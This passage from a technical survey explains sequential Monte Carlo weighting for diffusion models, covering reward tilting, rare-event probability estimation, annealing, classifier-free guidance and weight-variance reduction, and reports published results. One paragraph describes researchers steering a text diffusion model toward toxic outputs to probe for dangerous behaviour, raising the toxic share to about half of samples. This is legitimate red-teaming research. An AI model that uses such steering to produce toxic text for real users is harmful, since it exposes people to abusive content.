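on the log scale. Adding the change in the log twist gives the incremental weight:

log w = u_{t−h}(x′) − u_t(x) − g_t √h ⟨b_t(x), ξ⟩ − ½ g_t² h ‖b_t(x)‖².

The difference u_{t−h}(x′) − u_t(x) raises the weight of a particle whose expected reward has improved. The other two terms are the Gaussian correction for the added drift. If the noise ξ points along the added drift, the particle's move is much more likely under the guided sampler than under the model, and the inner product lowers its weight. The squared term applies even when ξ = 0, because the particle is then at the centre of the guided Gaussian but away from the centre of the model's Gaussian.

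Over a whole path, the changes in u_t add up to λ r(x_0), and the Gaussian corrections multiply to the ratio of the path's probability under the model to its probability under the guided sampler. Weighting each path by exp(λ r(x_0)) times this ratio therefore turns averages over guided paths into averages over p(x) exp(λ r(x)). The densities p_t cancel, so the network only needs to supply scores. The weights are also exact at any step size, if p is taken to be the distribution that the unguided sampler produces with the same steps.

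Subedi and colleagues note that computing the weight takes no extra network calls, because the sampler has already computed the push and drawn the noise. The formula applies only when each step adds noise and has a mean that depends on a single score evaluation. It does not cover the noise-free equation or solvers such as stochastic Heun, which evaluate the score a second time at a noisy intermediate point.

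In the shifted Gaussian example from the first section, p = N(0,1) and r(x) = x, so the denoised estimate is D_t(x) = a_t x. The simple choice u_t(x) = λ r(D_t(x)) = λ a_t x then equals the log of the exact h-function up to a constant, which cancels when we normalise the weights. If b_t = ∇u_t, the change in u_t and the Gaussian correction cancel as the steps shrink, so all weights stay equal.

If b_t = 0, the log weight gained between noise levels t and t′ has variance λ²(a_{t′}² − a_t²). These variances sum to λ² over the whole path, the same as for plain reweighting. Resampling K times, at equal intervals of a_t², gives an ESS fraction of exp(−λ²/K) at each stage. For λ = 3, this is 37% with nine stages and 90% with ninety, compared with 0.012% for a single reweighting at the end.

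### Choosing the push and the look-ahead

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which uses the reward at the denoised estimate for both parts, setting u_t(x) = λ r(D_t(x)) and b_t = ∇u_t. With one particle, the weights have no effect and the method reduces to ordinary gradient guidance. The method needs a differentiable reward and a backward pass through the denoiser for every particle at every step, so running it with N particles takes a constant multiple of N times the compute of generating one unguided sample.

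In two-dimensional problems with known answers, the squared error of the sampler's estimated mean fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of particles, while the error from guidance alone stayed fixed however many samples were drawn. On handwritten digits, 64 particles made almost every sample match the requested digit, as judged by the classifier that also supplied the reward. In that test, weighting the guided samples once at the end worked about as well as resampling along the way, so most of the benefit came from guidance and the final weighting.

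Wu and colleagues also designed proteins around a fixed functional fragment. They ran SMC with eight particles on a model that had not been trained for this task and compared it with RFdiffusion, which had. Each method had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 problems, and the other two were ties. Among the untied problems, SMC did better on nine of the twelve with fewer than 100 residues (the units of a protein chain), but on only two of the ten longer ones. They suspect this difference is partly because the underlying model produces fewer usable long proteins.

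Many rewards have no usable gradient. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents Feynman–Kac steering, which can set b_t = 0 and use only reward values. The reward can then be any program that returns a number, and the model can generate text as well as images. The method requires N unguided runs, plus a reward evaluation for each particle whenever the sampler resamples. In the paper's image tests, the sampler used four particles and λ = 10, resampled at five points in 100 steps, and returned the particle with the highest reward.

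| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Seconds | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided sample | 2.4 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| One sample with gradient guidance | 20 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | – | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 8.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Steering plus gradient guidance, 4 particles | 55 | 1.29 | 0.56 |

The method used ImageReward as its reward, while GenEval separately checks whether the image contains what the prompt describes. Most of the improvement over a single sample comes from best-of-4, and resampling midway adds less. Because the method returned only the best particle, these scores measure how well it finds high rewards and do not test whether it samples from the tilted distribution.

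Resampling midway matters much more when the desired property is rare. Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a text diffusion model, towards toxic text to probe for dangerous behaviour. The reward classifier labelled 0.3% of unsteered samples toxic, compared with 3.7% of best-of-8 samples and 53.4% of samples steered with eight particles. They scored each particle midway by averaging the exponentiated reward over four sampled completions. This average is the plug-in estimate of the h-function from the previous section, used here to weight particles instead of guiding them. Using 16 completions raised the toxic share to 64.7%.

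The framework allows any sequence of factors, called potentials, whose product along a path is exp(λ r(x_0)). The "difference" potential is the incremental weight derived above with b_t = 0. The "max" potential multiplies each particle's weight by its exponentiated best reward so far at each resampling and divides out the excess at the end. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the max potential scored 0.616 on GenEval, averaged over all particles, compared with 0.578 for the difference potential. Singhal and colleagues found that the max potential can make the particles less diverse. Its repeated factors favour the particles with the highest rewards so far more strongly than the tilt does, and the division at the end cannot bring back particles that resampling has already removed. This matters with only four particles, though not in the limit of many.

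The incremental weight also follows from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the probability ratio of two diffusions with different drifts as an integral along the path. The one-step formula above is the simplest discretisation of this integral. Wang and colleagues build their algorithm, URGE, on the same integral. The weight uses only values of the reward, so the method needs a reward gradient only if the chosen push contains one.

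Earlier correctors computed weights from a particle's position alone, which required the score and the reward's Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives). Wang and colleagues prove that averaging the path weight over all paths that arrive at a point gives the position-based weight in the limit of small steps. The path weight therefore has the same target but can be noisier. Most of the extra noise cancels when b_t = ∇u_t, as in the Gaussian example. On four image-restoration tasks, URGE came within 0.15 decibels of a stochastic sampler with position-based weights.

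On a 30-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, including the Gaussian correction in the weight reduced the error. The error in the mean was 7.14 with guidance alone, 4.86 with guidance weighted by only the reward difference, and 3.20 with the full path weight. Wang and colleagues report that the released code for Feynman–Kac steering uses only the reward difference; the published algorithm includes the correction. In their image experiments with four particles, URGE reached an ImageReward of 1.00 and Feynman–Kac steering 0.84, but the proposal was the base model without guidance. In that case the URGE weight is identical to the difference potential, so the gap probably comes from other settings, such as the choice of potential or how often each sampler resampled.

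### What the weights guarantee

SMC is consistent, meaning the weighted particles converge to the target as N grows. Wu and colleagues prove this assuming that the twist on clean data equals exp(λ r) exactly, the ratios of successive twists are positive and bounded, and the gradient of the log twist is bounded. They also assume that the proposal is slightly noisier than the model, but they think this assumption is unnecessary. They consider the gradient condition the strongest, because a denoiser can change sharply close to t = 0. None of the conditions requires the twist to be close to the true h-function.

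The average final weight is also an unbiased estimate of Z_λ for every N, regardless of how poor the push is or which resampling threshold is used, but it can still be inaccurate. In the shifted Gaussian example at λ = 3, Z_λ is 90, but reweighting four unguided samples typically gives about 6. Roughly nine in ten runs underestimate Z_λ, and rare, very large estimates bring the average up to Z_λ.

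Small runs also give biased samples, because the normalised weights are ratios of random estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Repeating a four-particle run a thousand times and keeping one sample from each does not remove the bias, because every run has the same bias. We can instead weight each run by its own estimate of Z_λ. The weighted averages then converge to the correct values as the number of runs grows, though a few runs may have most of the weight.

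Resampling can also produce near-duplicate samples. Copies made early in generation drift apart as later steps add noise, but copies made near t = 0 stay almost identical. A run with equal final weights and an ESS of N may therefore contain only a few distinct samples.

### Estimating the probability of rare events

Sometimes the user wants the normalising constant itself. Subedi and colleagues estimate the probability p(E) of a rare event E under a diffusion model. Plain sampling counts how often E occurs in N samples, which gives a relative error of about 1/√(N p(E)). If p(E) is 10⁻⁵, a 10% error requires ten million samples. Their method, DireSMC, steers particles into E and uses the weights to estimate p(E).

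They consider events of the form φ(x) ≥ τ, such as a regional temperature above a threshold. A reward that is zero inside E and minus infinity outside would give the right target, but it has no gradient to follow. They replace it with

exp(u_0(x)) = Φ((φ(x) − τ)/δ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and δ is a small smoothing width. This function is at least 1/2 inside the event and falls off smoothly outside, so particles beyond the edge still feel a pull. For a linear φ and a Gaussian approximation to the clean sample, the look-ahead has a closed form:

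u_t(x) = κ_t log Φ((φ(D_t(x)) − τ) / √(δ² + V_t)).

Here V_t is the estimated variance of φ(X_0) given the noisy state, from the same formula as in reward damping. The factor κ_t rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at clean data, because the look-ahead is unreliable at high noise. The push is ∇u_t. At the end, the estimator divides out the smoothing:

p̂(E) = (1/N) Σ_i w_i exp(−u_0(x_i)) 1[x_i ∈ E].

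By the argument above, this is unbiased for any δ and any schedule κ_t that has these end values.

The weights collected along the path are essential for estimating the normalising constant. When Subedi and colleagues drew 25,000 exact samples from the smoothed tilt and estimated the constant from those samples alone, they got a probability of 0.198 for an event whose true probability is 0.0069. With the true constant supplied, 100 samples gave an error below 1%. The first estimate was poor because the constant depends on the region where p has most of its mass, and samples from the tilt almost never fall there.

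Without resampling, the relative variance obeys

Var[p̂(E)] / p(E)² ≤ (1/N) [ (Z / (c p(E)))² (1 + χ²) − 1 ].

In this bound, Z is the average of exp(u_0) under p, and c is a lower bound on exp(u_0) inside the event, here 1/2. The chi-squared divergence χ² is between the ideal paths, which follow the exact h-function, and the guided paths. For small δ, Z is close to p(E), so the squared factor is about 4. If the steering is nearly perfect, χ² is close to zero and the relative variance is at most about 3/N, however rare the event. With a hard event reward (c = 1) and no steering, 1 + χ² equals 1/p(E), and the bound reproduces the error of plain sampling. Rarity therefore affects the error through the quality of the steering, but the theorem does not show that a given push stays good as events become rarer.

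Subedi and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of seven Gaussians, using thresholds with probabilities from 6.9 × 10⁻³ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The mixture's rare region has two separate lobes, so a sampler that finds only one of them gives the wrong answer. They used 1,000 particles, resampled at half the maximum ESS, and refreshed the particles after each resampling. With these settings, the relative error stayed flat across the thresholds. It fell like 1/√N as they increased the number of particles N. Refreshing took only 1.6% more network calls and gave the lowest error at every N.

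The unbiasedness applies to the model as run, with its learned score and finite steps. In the same mixture, a trained network assigned the rarest event 23% too much probability, and DireSMC recovered the network's value rather than the true one. The error from finite steps is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, but at a fixed number of steps it grows as the event gets rarer. The refresh step also adds a small error, because its accept-or-reject test estimates density ratios from the score. This step was switched off near the clean end, where a learned score makes these estimates unreliable.

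Their larger test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physics-based climate model. It generates monthly maps of temperature, precipitation, humidity and wind for a given level of global warming. They estimated the probability of a July that is both extremely hot and extremely dry over the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. They ran 1,024 particles for 200 steps, repeated this 16 times, and compared the estimates with about ten million plain samples.

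| Probability of the event | Estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 7% | 9× |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 11% | 47× |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 8% | 1,413× |

The speed-up compares the computation plain sampling would need to reach the same relative error with the computation the guided sampler uses, including guidance. Judging from the figures, a guided particle takes about seven or eight times as much computation as an unguided one. For common events, this overhead cancels much of the gain. For the rarest event, plain sampling would need about 11 million samples to match one run of 1,024 particles.

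The speed-up of 1,413 is accurate only to within about a third, because it depends on a variance estimated from sixteen runs. The reference for the rarest event is based on roughly 140 occurrences, so it has an error of about 8% that the ±0.02 does not include. Neither error changes the order of magnitude. The settings came from a pilot study on the mildest hot-and-dry event, and the sampler stayed accurate on the rarer ones without further tuning.

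DireSMC also worked when they fixed the threshold at a July temperature anomaly of 5.81 K over the region and varied global warming from 0 to 4 K. The estimated probability rose from about 10⁻⁶ to near certainty, and DireSMC tracked this rise with the same settings throughout. With equal computation, no plain-sampling run recorded more than one such event at 1 K of warming or less.

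## Sequential Monte Carlo for annealing and classifier-free guidance

The weights for annealing include the factor p^{β−1}, but a diffusion model provides only scores. The Feynman–Kac correctors of Skreta and colleagues compute this factor step by step from the scores along each particle's path. The same calculation gives weights for classifier-free guidance, which normally has none.

### A path made of powers

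The corrector for annealing uses the intermediate targets

q_t(x) = p_t(x)^β / Z_t.

At t = 1 this distribution is easy to sample, because a Gaussian raised to the power β is a Gaussian with its variance divided by β. At t = 0 it is the annealed distribution. In between, its score is β times s_t, which the model provides.

Adding noise to annealed data would give a different path from q_t. If p = N(0,1) and the noise has variance σ², the noised annealed data have variance 1/β + σ², while q_t has variance (1 + σ²)/β. The score of the noised annealed data is intractable, as *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) notes. SMC doesn't need this score because it can follow any path that ends at the target, as long as we can compute the weights between successive noise levels.

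The exponent stays at β throughout. Raising it gradually from 1 would multiply the weights by a power of p_t at each increase, which would again require estimating the density.

### Deriving the weights

As noise is removed, the density of the noised data changes at the rate

−∂_t log p_t = ∇·f_t + f_t·s_t − ½ g_t² (∇·s_t + ‖s_t‖²).

This is the Fokker–Planck equation, the standard equation for the density of a diffusing particle, divided by p_t and read from noise to data. The term ∇·s_t is the sum of the second derivatives of log p_t, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Multiplying everything by β gives the change that the path requires:

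−∂_t log q_t = β∇·f_t + β f_t·s_t − ½ β g_t² (∇·s_t + ‖s_t‖²) + constant.

Now suppose that the particles already follow q_t and take a small step with the obvious drift, −f_t + β g_t² s_t, and the usual noise g_t. The same equation, applied to this drift, gives the change that the step produces:

∇·f_t + β f_t·s_t − ½ β g_t² ∇·s_t − ½ β² g_t² ‖s_t‖².

The terms in f_t·s_t and ∇·s_t match. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (β−1)∇·f_t + ½ β(β−1) g_t² ‖s_t‖², up to a constant. For the usual linear drifts, ∇·f_t is the same at every x and cancels when we normalise the weights. The rest goes into the weights, so a step of length h adds

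h · ½ β(β−1) g_t² ‖s_t(x)‖²

to a particle's log weight. By the Feynman–Kac formula, particles that start from q_1, move with this drift and noise, and accumulate these weights represent q_t at every noise level. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the velocity moves the particles and a potential accumulates in their log weights. The sampler has already computed the score, so the weights take almost no extra work.

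Different combinations of drift and noise can target the same q_t. For particles that follow q_t, reducing the noise variance from g_t² to κg_t² has the same effect on the density as adding a drift towards denser regions, so we can compensate by reducing the score term. The drift becomes −f_t + ½(1+κ)β g_t² s_t, and the weights stay the same. Skreta and colleagues call κ = 1 the "target score" sampler. Their "tempered noise" sampler has κ = 1/β, which multiplies the score by (β+1)/2 instead of β and divides the noise variance by β. With κ = 0 the sampler adds no noise, so two copies of a particle never separate. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* notes that resampling is less well motivated in this case because the paths are deterministic.

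Matching terms in the same way gives the weights for targets that combine two models:

| Target | Score in the drift | Log weight gained per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| p^β | β s | ½ β(β−1) g² ‖s‖² |
| p₁^{1−β} p₂^β | (1−β) s₁ + β s₂ | ½ β(β−1) g² ‖s₁ − s₂‖² |
| p₁ p₂ | s₁ + s₂ | g² ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ |

The second row is classifier-free guidance. When β is above 1, particles gain weight on paths where the prompted and unprompted scores disagree, which supplies the correction that Jiang and Ma found missing. The third row describes samples that are likely under two models at once, and particles gain weight where the two models' scores point the same way.

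### The Gaussian case

Let p = N(0,1), and let the noise be "variance-exploding", which means that f_t = 0 and noise is added to the data without rescaling it. The noised data have variance v = 1 + σ_t² and score −x/v. Generation lowers v from a very large V to 1. With β = 2, the path q_t is N(0, v/2) and ends at the annealed variance of 1/2.

Let u be the variance of the particles in the target-score sampler without weights. When v falls by a small amount δ, the drift lowers u by 4uδ/v and the fresh noise raises it by δ. After a long run, u settles at cv for a constant c satisfying c = 4c − 1, so c = 1/3. With tempered noise, the drift lowers u by 3uδ/v and the noise raises it by δ/2, so c = 3c − 1/2 and c = 1/4. The final variances are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, while the correct value is 1/2. For general β they are 1/(2β−1) and 1/β², while the correct value is 1/β.

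During the same small step, the log weight of a particle at x grows by x²δ/v². Particles far from the centre gain the most, which widens the weighted distribution and raises its variance by 2u²δ/v², or δ/2 when u = v/2. With the target-score sampler, the variance then falls by 2δ from the drift and rises by δ from the noise and δ/2 from the weights. With tempered noise, it falls by 3δ/2 from the drift and rises by δ/2 from the noise and δ/2 from the weights. The net change in both cases is −δ/2, which equals the change in v/2, so particles that start on the path stay on it and finish with variance 1/2.

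The target-score particles must start with variance V/2. If they start as ordinary noise with variance V, then in the limit of many particles their weighted variance equals v throughout sampling, and the result is the original N(0,1) with no annealing.

Resampling is also essential. If we multiply the target-score weights along the whole path and apply the product once at the end, its variance is infinite when V exceeds about 2.5. Skreta and colleagues resample at every step, so each weight covers only a short move. In practice, they resample only within an "active interval" of noise levels and ignore the weights outside it, which improves sample quality and diversity but leaves part of the bias uncorrected.

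The remaining bias depends on where the resampling interval lies. In the Gaussian example, a target-score sampler that starts resampling only when v has fallen to 10 still reaches a variance of 0.487. One that resamples from the beginning but stops at v = 2 ends at 0.354, close to the uncorrected 1/3, because the drift keeps narrowing the distribution after resampling stops and quickly undoes the earlier correction. An example with a single Gaussian cannot show how resampling affects the balance between modes, but it suggests that the steps near the data matter a great deal for the spread within a mode.

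### Weights from transition probabilities

He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RNE*, obtain the weights by another route, the Radon–Nikodym estimator. Write K⁻(x′ | x) for the probability density of the model's denoising step from x at time t to x′ at time t−h, and K⁺(x | x′) for that of the noising step back. Bayes' rule requires p_t(x) K⁻(x′ | x) = p_{t−h}(x′) K⁺(x | x′), so

p_{t−h}(x′) / p_t(x) = K⁻(x′ | x) / K⁺(x | x′).

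The left side contains two unknown densities. For small steps, the right side is a ratio of two Gaussians that the sampler can evaluate.

Let A(x′ | x) be the step that the sampler actually takes, and let B(x | x′) be any noising step we like. The weight for annealing is

w = [K⁻(x′ | x) / K⁺(x | x′)]^β · B(x | x′) / A(x′ | x).

The formula compares q_{t−h}(x′) B(x | x′), the desired distribution of the pair, with q_t(x) A(x′ | x), the distribution the sampler produces. Since B is a normalised density in x, integrating the desired distribution over x gives q_{t−h}(x′) for any B. If A is the target-score step and B is the model's ordinary noising step, the formula reduces to the Feynman–Kac corrector as the steps shrink.

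Other choices of A and B can make the weights more even. He et al. use a fraction c_a of the full annealed score term, β g_t² s_t, in A and add a fraction c_b of it to the drift of B. The two fractions must sum to 1 for B to reverse A along the path. In the Gaussian example, c_a = 3/4 and c_b = 1/4 keep the particles at variance v/2, so all weights stay equal. Computing the weights from the transition ratio requires only scores, whereas deriving them by matching terms would leave ∇·s_t in the formula.

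They tested this on alanine dipeptide, annealing a model from 800 K to 300 K (β ≈ 2.7) in 50 batches of 500 particles. They measured the total variation distance between the energy histograms of the generated and reference samples, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. It was 0.794 without weights, 0.338 with the Feynman–Kac corrector and 0.034 with c_a = 0.6 and c_b = 0.4. When they varied both fractions, the weights varied least when c_a + c_b was within 0.2 of 1. The best balance for sample quality depended on the target, partly because uneven weights can make the sampler lose modes. The energies improved, but the samples lost some diversity. The Wasserstein distance to the reference samples, which measures how far samples would have to move to match them, rose from 0.173 without weights to 0.253.

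He and colleagues also identify a limit on the accuracy of annealing. For a reward tilt, β = 1, and we can choose B to be the exact reversal of the model's own steps. We cannot compute this reversal, but it also takes the place of K⁺, so it cancels and leaves the exact weight of the previous section even if the score is wrong. For annealing, the reversal is raised to the power β, so it is no longer normalised. Its normalising constant depends on x′, so B cannot cancel it. Errors from the learned score and from finite steps therefore remain in the annealing weights however many particles we use.

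The ratio also becomes unstable if the noise level changes quickly between steps, because K⁻ and K⁺ then have different variances. He et al. correct this with a reference diffusion that starts from a Gaussian, so all its densities are known. They compare denoising steps with the reference's denoising steps, and do the same for noising steps, which removes the mismatch without extra network calls.

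Both approaches also work on discrete data. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) derives annealed, product and reward-weighted samplers for discrete diffusion models, using learned probability ratios in place of scores. It applies them to magnetic spin systems, programming problems and protein sequences.

### Annealing and reward together

One formula covers annealing and reward tilting at once. With u_t the log twist from the previous section, the path is now q_t ∝ p_t^β exp(u_t), and its score is β s_t + ∇u_t. Simulating with the drift −f_t + g_t²(β s_t + ∇u_t) and noise g_t leaves a remainder that Ren and colleagues collect into a single rate. In the present notation, the log weight grows per unit of generation time by

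G_t = −∂_t u_t + (β−1)∇·f_t + ½ g_t² [Δu_t + β(β−1)‖s_t‖²] + ∇u_t · (−f_t + β g_t² s_t + ½ g_t² ∇u_t).

The first term is the change in the twist as noise is removed. The formula reduces to the annealing weight when u_t = 0 and to the position-based weight for a reward tilt when β = 1. The product ∇u_t · β g_t² s_t appears only when both the twist and the score are present, so we cannot simply add the annealing weight to a twist term that ignores the model.

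Ren and colleagues focus on twice-differentiable rewards, such as physical energies, because of the Laplacian Δu_t. The transition formula does not require second derivatives. Multiplying its weight by exp(u_{t−h}(x′) − u_t(x)) gives the weight for the combined target.

### Cooling a Lennard-Jones cluster

Skreta and colleagues first tested the annealing corrector on a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians with exact scores and β = 3. The weights reduced the total variation distance to the target from 0.49 to 0.37 for the target-score sampler and from 0.64 to 0.51 for tempered noise, which tended to drop modes.

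They next tested 13 particles that interact through the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard model of atoms that repel each other at short range and attract at longer range. They trained a diffusion sampler from the energy function at temperature 2 and annealed it to lower temperatures in 1,000 steps. Resampling began at t = 0.99, where they drew the samples from a Gaussian, because starting there made results vary much less between runs. The reference samples came from long Markov chain runs. The errors below are Wasserstein distances between histograms of interatomic distances (distance error) or total energies (energy error), averaged over three runs.

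| Temperature | Sampler | Distance error, unweighted | Distance error, weighted | Energy error, unweighted | Energy error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (β = 1.33) | Target score | 0.168 | 0.083 | 5.34 | 3.37 |
| 1.5 | Tempered noise | 0.095 | 0.066 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 (β = 2.5) | Target score | 0.189 | 0.048 | 14.73 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | Tempered noise | 0.108 | 0.047 | 6.49 | 7.02 |

The weights reduced every distance error and all but one of the energy errors. The analysis discarded samples with very high energies, about 2–3% of the unweighted samples and none of the weighted ones, which made the unweighted samplers look somewhat better.

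Skreta and colleagues conclude that tempered noise is better for mild cooling and the target score is better for strong cooling. At temperature 0.9, tempered noise had the lower energy error, 4.38 against 6.22. The claim about strong cooling is doubtful because at temperature 0.8 the target score's error of 6.25 has a standard deviation of 2.71 across runs, so it does not differ clearly from the 7.02 for tempered noise.

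Annealing with either weighted sampler also gave lower energy errors than models trained directly at temperatures 1.5 and 0.8, which had errors of 4.47 and 9.79. But at temperature 1.0, the directly trained model had the lower error, 1.35 against 2.63 for the better weighted sampler. Skreta and colleagues suspect this is because earlier work had tuned the training method at that temperature.

### Images from Stable Diffusion XL

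For classifier-free guidance, Skreta and colleagues used eight prompts that each described two objects of different colours, a hard task for image generators. Every method produced 16 images per prompt in 100 steps. With the full weights, a batch of 64 particles produced almost identical images, so they ran 16 batches and kept one image from each. They call this version "as is".

Their "clipped" version divided the log weights by a constant and resampled only within a time interval, since the weights varied most near the data. They do not state its endpoints. A single batch of 1,024 particles then gave about 16 distinct images.

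| Method | β | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrector, as is | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrector, clipped | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt. All three measures favour the corrector, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The corrected runs used a guidance strength chosen for its high scores, while plain guidance used the default. Each corrected image also required 64 particles instead of one. Best-of-64 with plain guidance would have been a fairer baseline, because choosing the best of several images accounted for most of the improvement in Singhal and colleagues' tests.

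The clipped version also no longer targets the geometric average. Dividing the log weights by a constant applies only part of the correction, and the Gaussian example suggests that stopping near the data undoes much of that part.

### Molecules with two properties

A drug may need to bind to two proteins at once. Skreta and colleagues took a diffusion model that generates molecules to fit one protein's binding site and sampled from (p₁p₂)^β, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's distributions conditioned on each protein. For each of 14 protein pairs, they generated 32 molecules at each of five sizes. All molecules in a batch had to have the same number of atoms, because the weights would otherwise favour larger ones.

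They chose the resampling interval on a single pair at β = 2. Without resampling, 99% of the molecules were valid and distinct. Resampling at every step improved the predicted binding but reduced this share to 48%. Resampling only for t ≤ 0.6 kept most of the improvement and left 89% valid and distinct, so they used this interval for all 14 pairs. Using weights then improved the average docking scores from −8.21 and −8.11 to −8.60 and −8.66 (lower means stronger predicted binding). The share of valid and distinct molecules fell from 94% to 88%, and a measure of diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

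In a second test, a text-conditioned model generated molecules as character strings from prompts asking for an inhibitor of a given protein. Skreta and colleagues combined the prompts for each pair of proteins in a set of three, generated batches of 512 molecules with tempered noise and β = 1.5, and used trained classifiers to predict binding. Because the weights were very uneven, the researchers divided them by 100, clipped the top 20%, and stopped resampling after 70% of the steps.

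With these changes, the weights raised five of the six average scores of the top ten molecules, but only one gain, from 0.550 to 0.617, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Changing the sampler and raising β had a larger effect. Without weights, the average score for the protein JNK3 rose from 0.212 with the target-score sampler at β = 0.5 to 0.341 with tempered noise at β = 1.5. Adding the weights to the second setup raised it only to 0.342.

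## Reducing the variance of the weights

Every step of sequential Monte Carlo adds a term to each particle's log weight, so small differences between particles build up, and exponentiating magnifies them. If the log weights are roughly Gaussian with variance ω, the ESS of N particles is about N exp(−ω), as in plain reweighting. Doubling the number of particles only doubles the ESS, while lowering ω by 1 multiplies it by about 2.7.

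Resampling makes the weights equal again, but each copied particle inherits its parent's whole path, so the population descends from fewer and fewer of the original particles. If parents are drawn independently, two given particles have the same parent with probability Σ w_i², which is 1/ESS. With 64 particles and an ESS of 32 at every resampling, two particles have a 47% chance of sharing an ancestor after 20 resamplings. With an ESS of 4, the chance is 76% after five. Systematic resampling loses ancestors more slowly when the weights are nearly equal, but it cannot help when a few particles have most of the weight. Particles with a common ancestor share features fixed in the early steps, such as the layout of a picture, which probably explains the almost identical images that Skreta and colleagues got from batches of 64.

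Several methods attack ω directly. They differ in what they require:

| Remedy | Derivatives of the reward | Training |
|---|---|---|
| An extra drift that evens out the weights | First and second | None |
| A learned twist | None | A small network, during sampling |
| Better starting noise | First | None |
| Look-ahead through a flow map | First | A flow map, once per model |

### Trading weights for drift

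Many combinations of drift and weights follow the same path of intermediate targets. Take the path from the previous section, q_t ∝ p_t^β exp(u_t), whose particles gain log weight at the rate G_t. An extra drift b(x) would change the density, but Ren and colleagues show that adding

∇·b(x) + b(x)·∇log q_t(x)

to the rate cancels the change exactly. The particles then represent q_t whatever b is. The sampler already has the score of q_t. The correction averages to zero under q_t, so b can be chosen purely to make the weights more even.

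Under some regularity conditions, a perfect drift exists. Write b = ∇A for a scalar function A. All weights stay equal if A solves

∇·(q_t ∇A) = −q_t (G_t − E[G_t]).

This is a Poisson equation. Its solution moves probability from regions where particles would lose weight to regions where they would gain it. Solving it at every step is infeasible in high dimensions, so DriftLite restricts b to weighted sums of at most three vector fields: ∇u_t, the score s_t and the model's forward drift f_t.

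Variance-controlling guidance picks the coefficients θ_i that minimise the variance of the total rate. Let k_i be the correction that field i alone would require. The variance of G_t + Σ θ_i k_i is quadratic in the coefficients, so the minimum solves

Σ_j E[k_i k_j] θ_j = −E[G_t k_i].

This is an ordinary least-squares fit with at most three unknowns, and the current weighted particles supply the averages.

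Energy-controlling guidance approximates A instead, as a weighted sum of u_t, log p_t and a potential for f_t. It minimises E[½‖∇A‖² − (G_t − E[G_t])A], which also leads to a small linear system. Completing the square shows that this is half the mean squared distance from ∇A to the perfect drift, up to a constant, so minimising it finds the drift closest to the perfect one. The variance version instead finds the drift that gives the most even weights. Ren and colleagues used only the variance version on larger problems because the energy version needs log p_t, which most diffusion models do not provide, and did slightly worse on Gaussian mixtures.

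In the Gaussian annealing example with β = 2, a particle at x gains log weight x²δ/v² when the noised variance v falls by δ. An outward drift of x/(2v) per unit of v adds a correction of δ/(2v) − x²δ/v². The x² terms cancel, so every particle gains the same log weight. This drift is −½ times the score, so the least-squares fit would find it exactly. Adding it leaves three quarters of the full annealed score term, the same balance that kept the weights equal in the method of He and colleagues.

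Ren and colleagues measured the effect on a 30-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians with exact scores, 8,192 particles and β = 2.2. Both versions reduced the variance of the log-weight rate by several orders of magnitude compared with ordinary guided SMC, and the ESS stayed stable throughout the run. On four particles in a plane with a double-well energy, annealed with β = 2, the variance-controlling drift only delayed the fall in ESS. The ESS fell when the variance curves of all the methods met, which Ren and colleagues think is when the modes split.

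The Poisson equation makes that explanation plausible. To shift probability between two separated modes, the drift has to move it through the nearly empty region between them. The speed needed there is the flow divided by q_t, which becomes very large as q_t approaches zero. A weighted sum of three smooth local fields is unlikely to produce such speeds, so resampling still has to correct the proportion of samples in each mode.

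The third test used Boltz-2, a diffusion model that predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together. The reward penalised physically impossible structures. Ren and colleagues plot the ESS for three complexes, and in all three their method's ESS stayed well above that of guided SMC through the middle and late stages of sampling, even with few particles.

DriftLite's extra run time depends on which derivatives the fit uses. The score field requires ∇·s_t, which DriftLite can estimate by differentiating the network along random directions, and the reward field requires the Laplacian of u_t. DriftLite took about 6 times as long as guided SMC on the mixture, where scores take almost no time to compute, and 2.4 times as long on the double-well system. On Boltz-2, the run times were within half a percent of each other, at 31.8 seconds per complex, because the fit used only the reward gradient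 and guided SMC already computes the reward's Laplacian. The extra time seems worthwhile on the mixture, where DriftLite with an eighth of the particles and half the steps of guided SMC finished sooner and was still far more accurate.

A sampler can also run several passes, each starting from the drift that the previous pass found. At β = 2.5, the variance of the weights fell with every pass. Once the weights are even enough, however, making them more even does little to improve the samples. At β = 3, the maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between the samples and the reference that is zero for a perfect match) stayed at 0.018 to 0.019 over nine passes of the variance-controlling version.

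### Learning a twist from weighted paths

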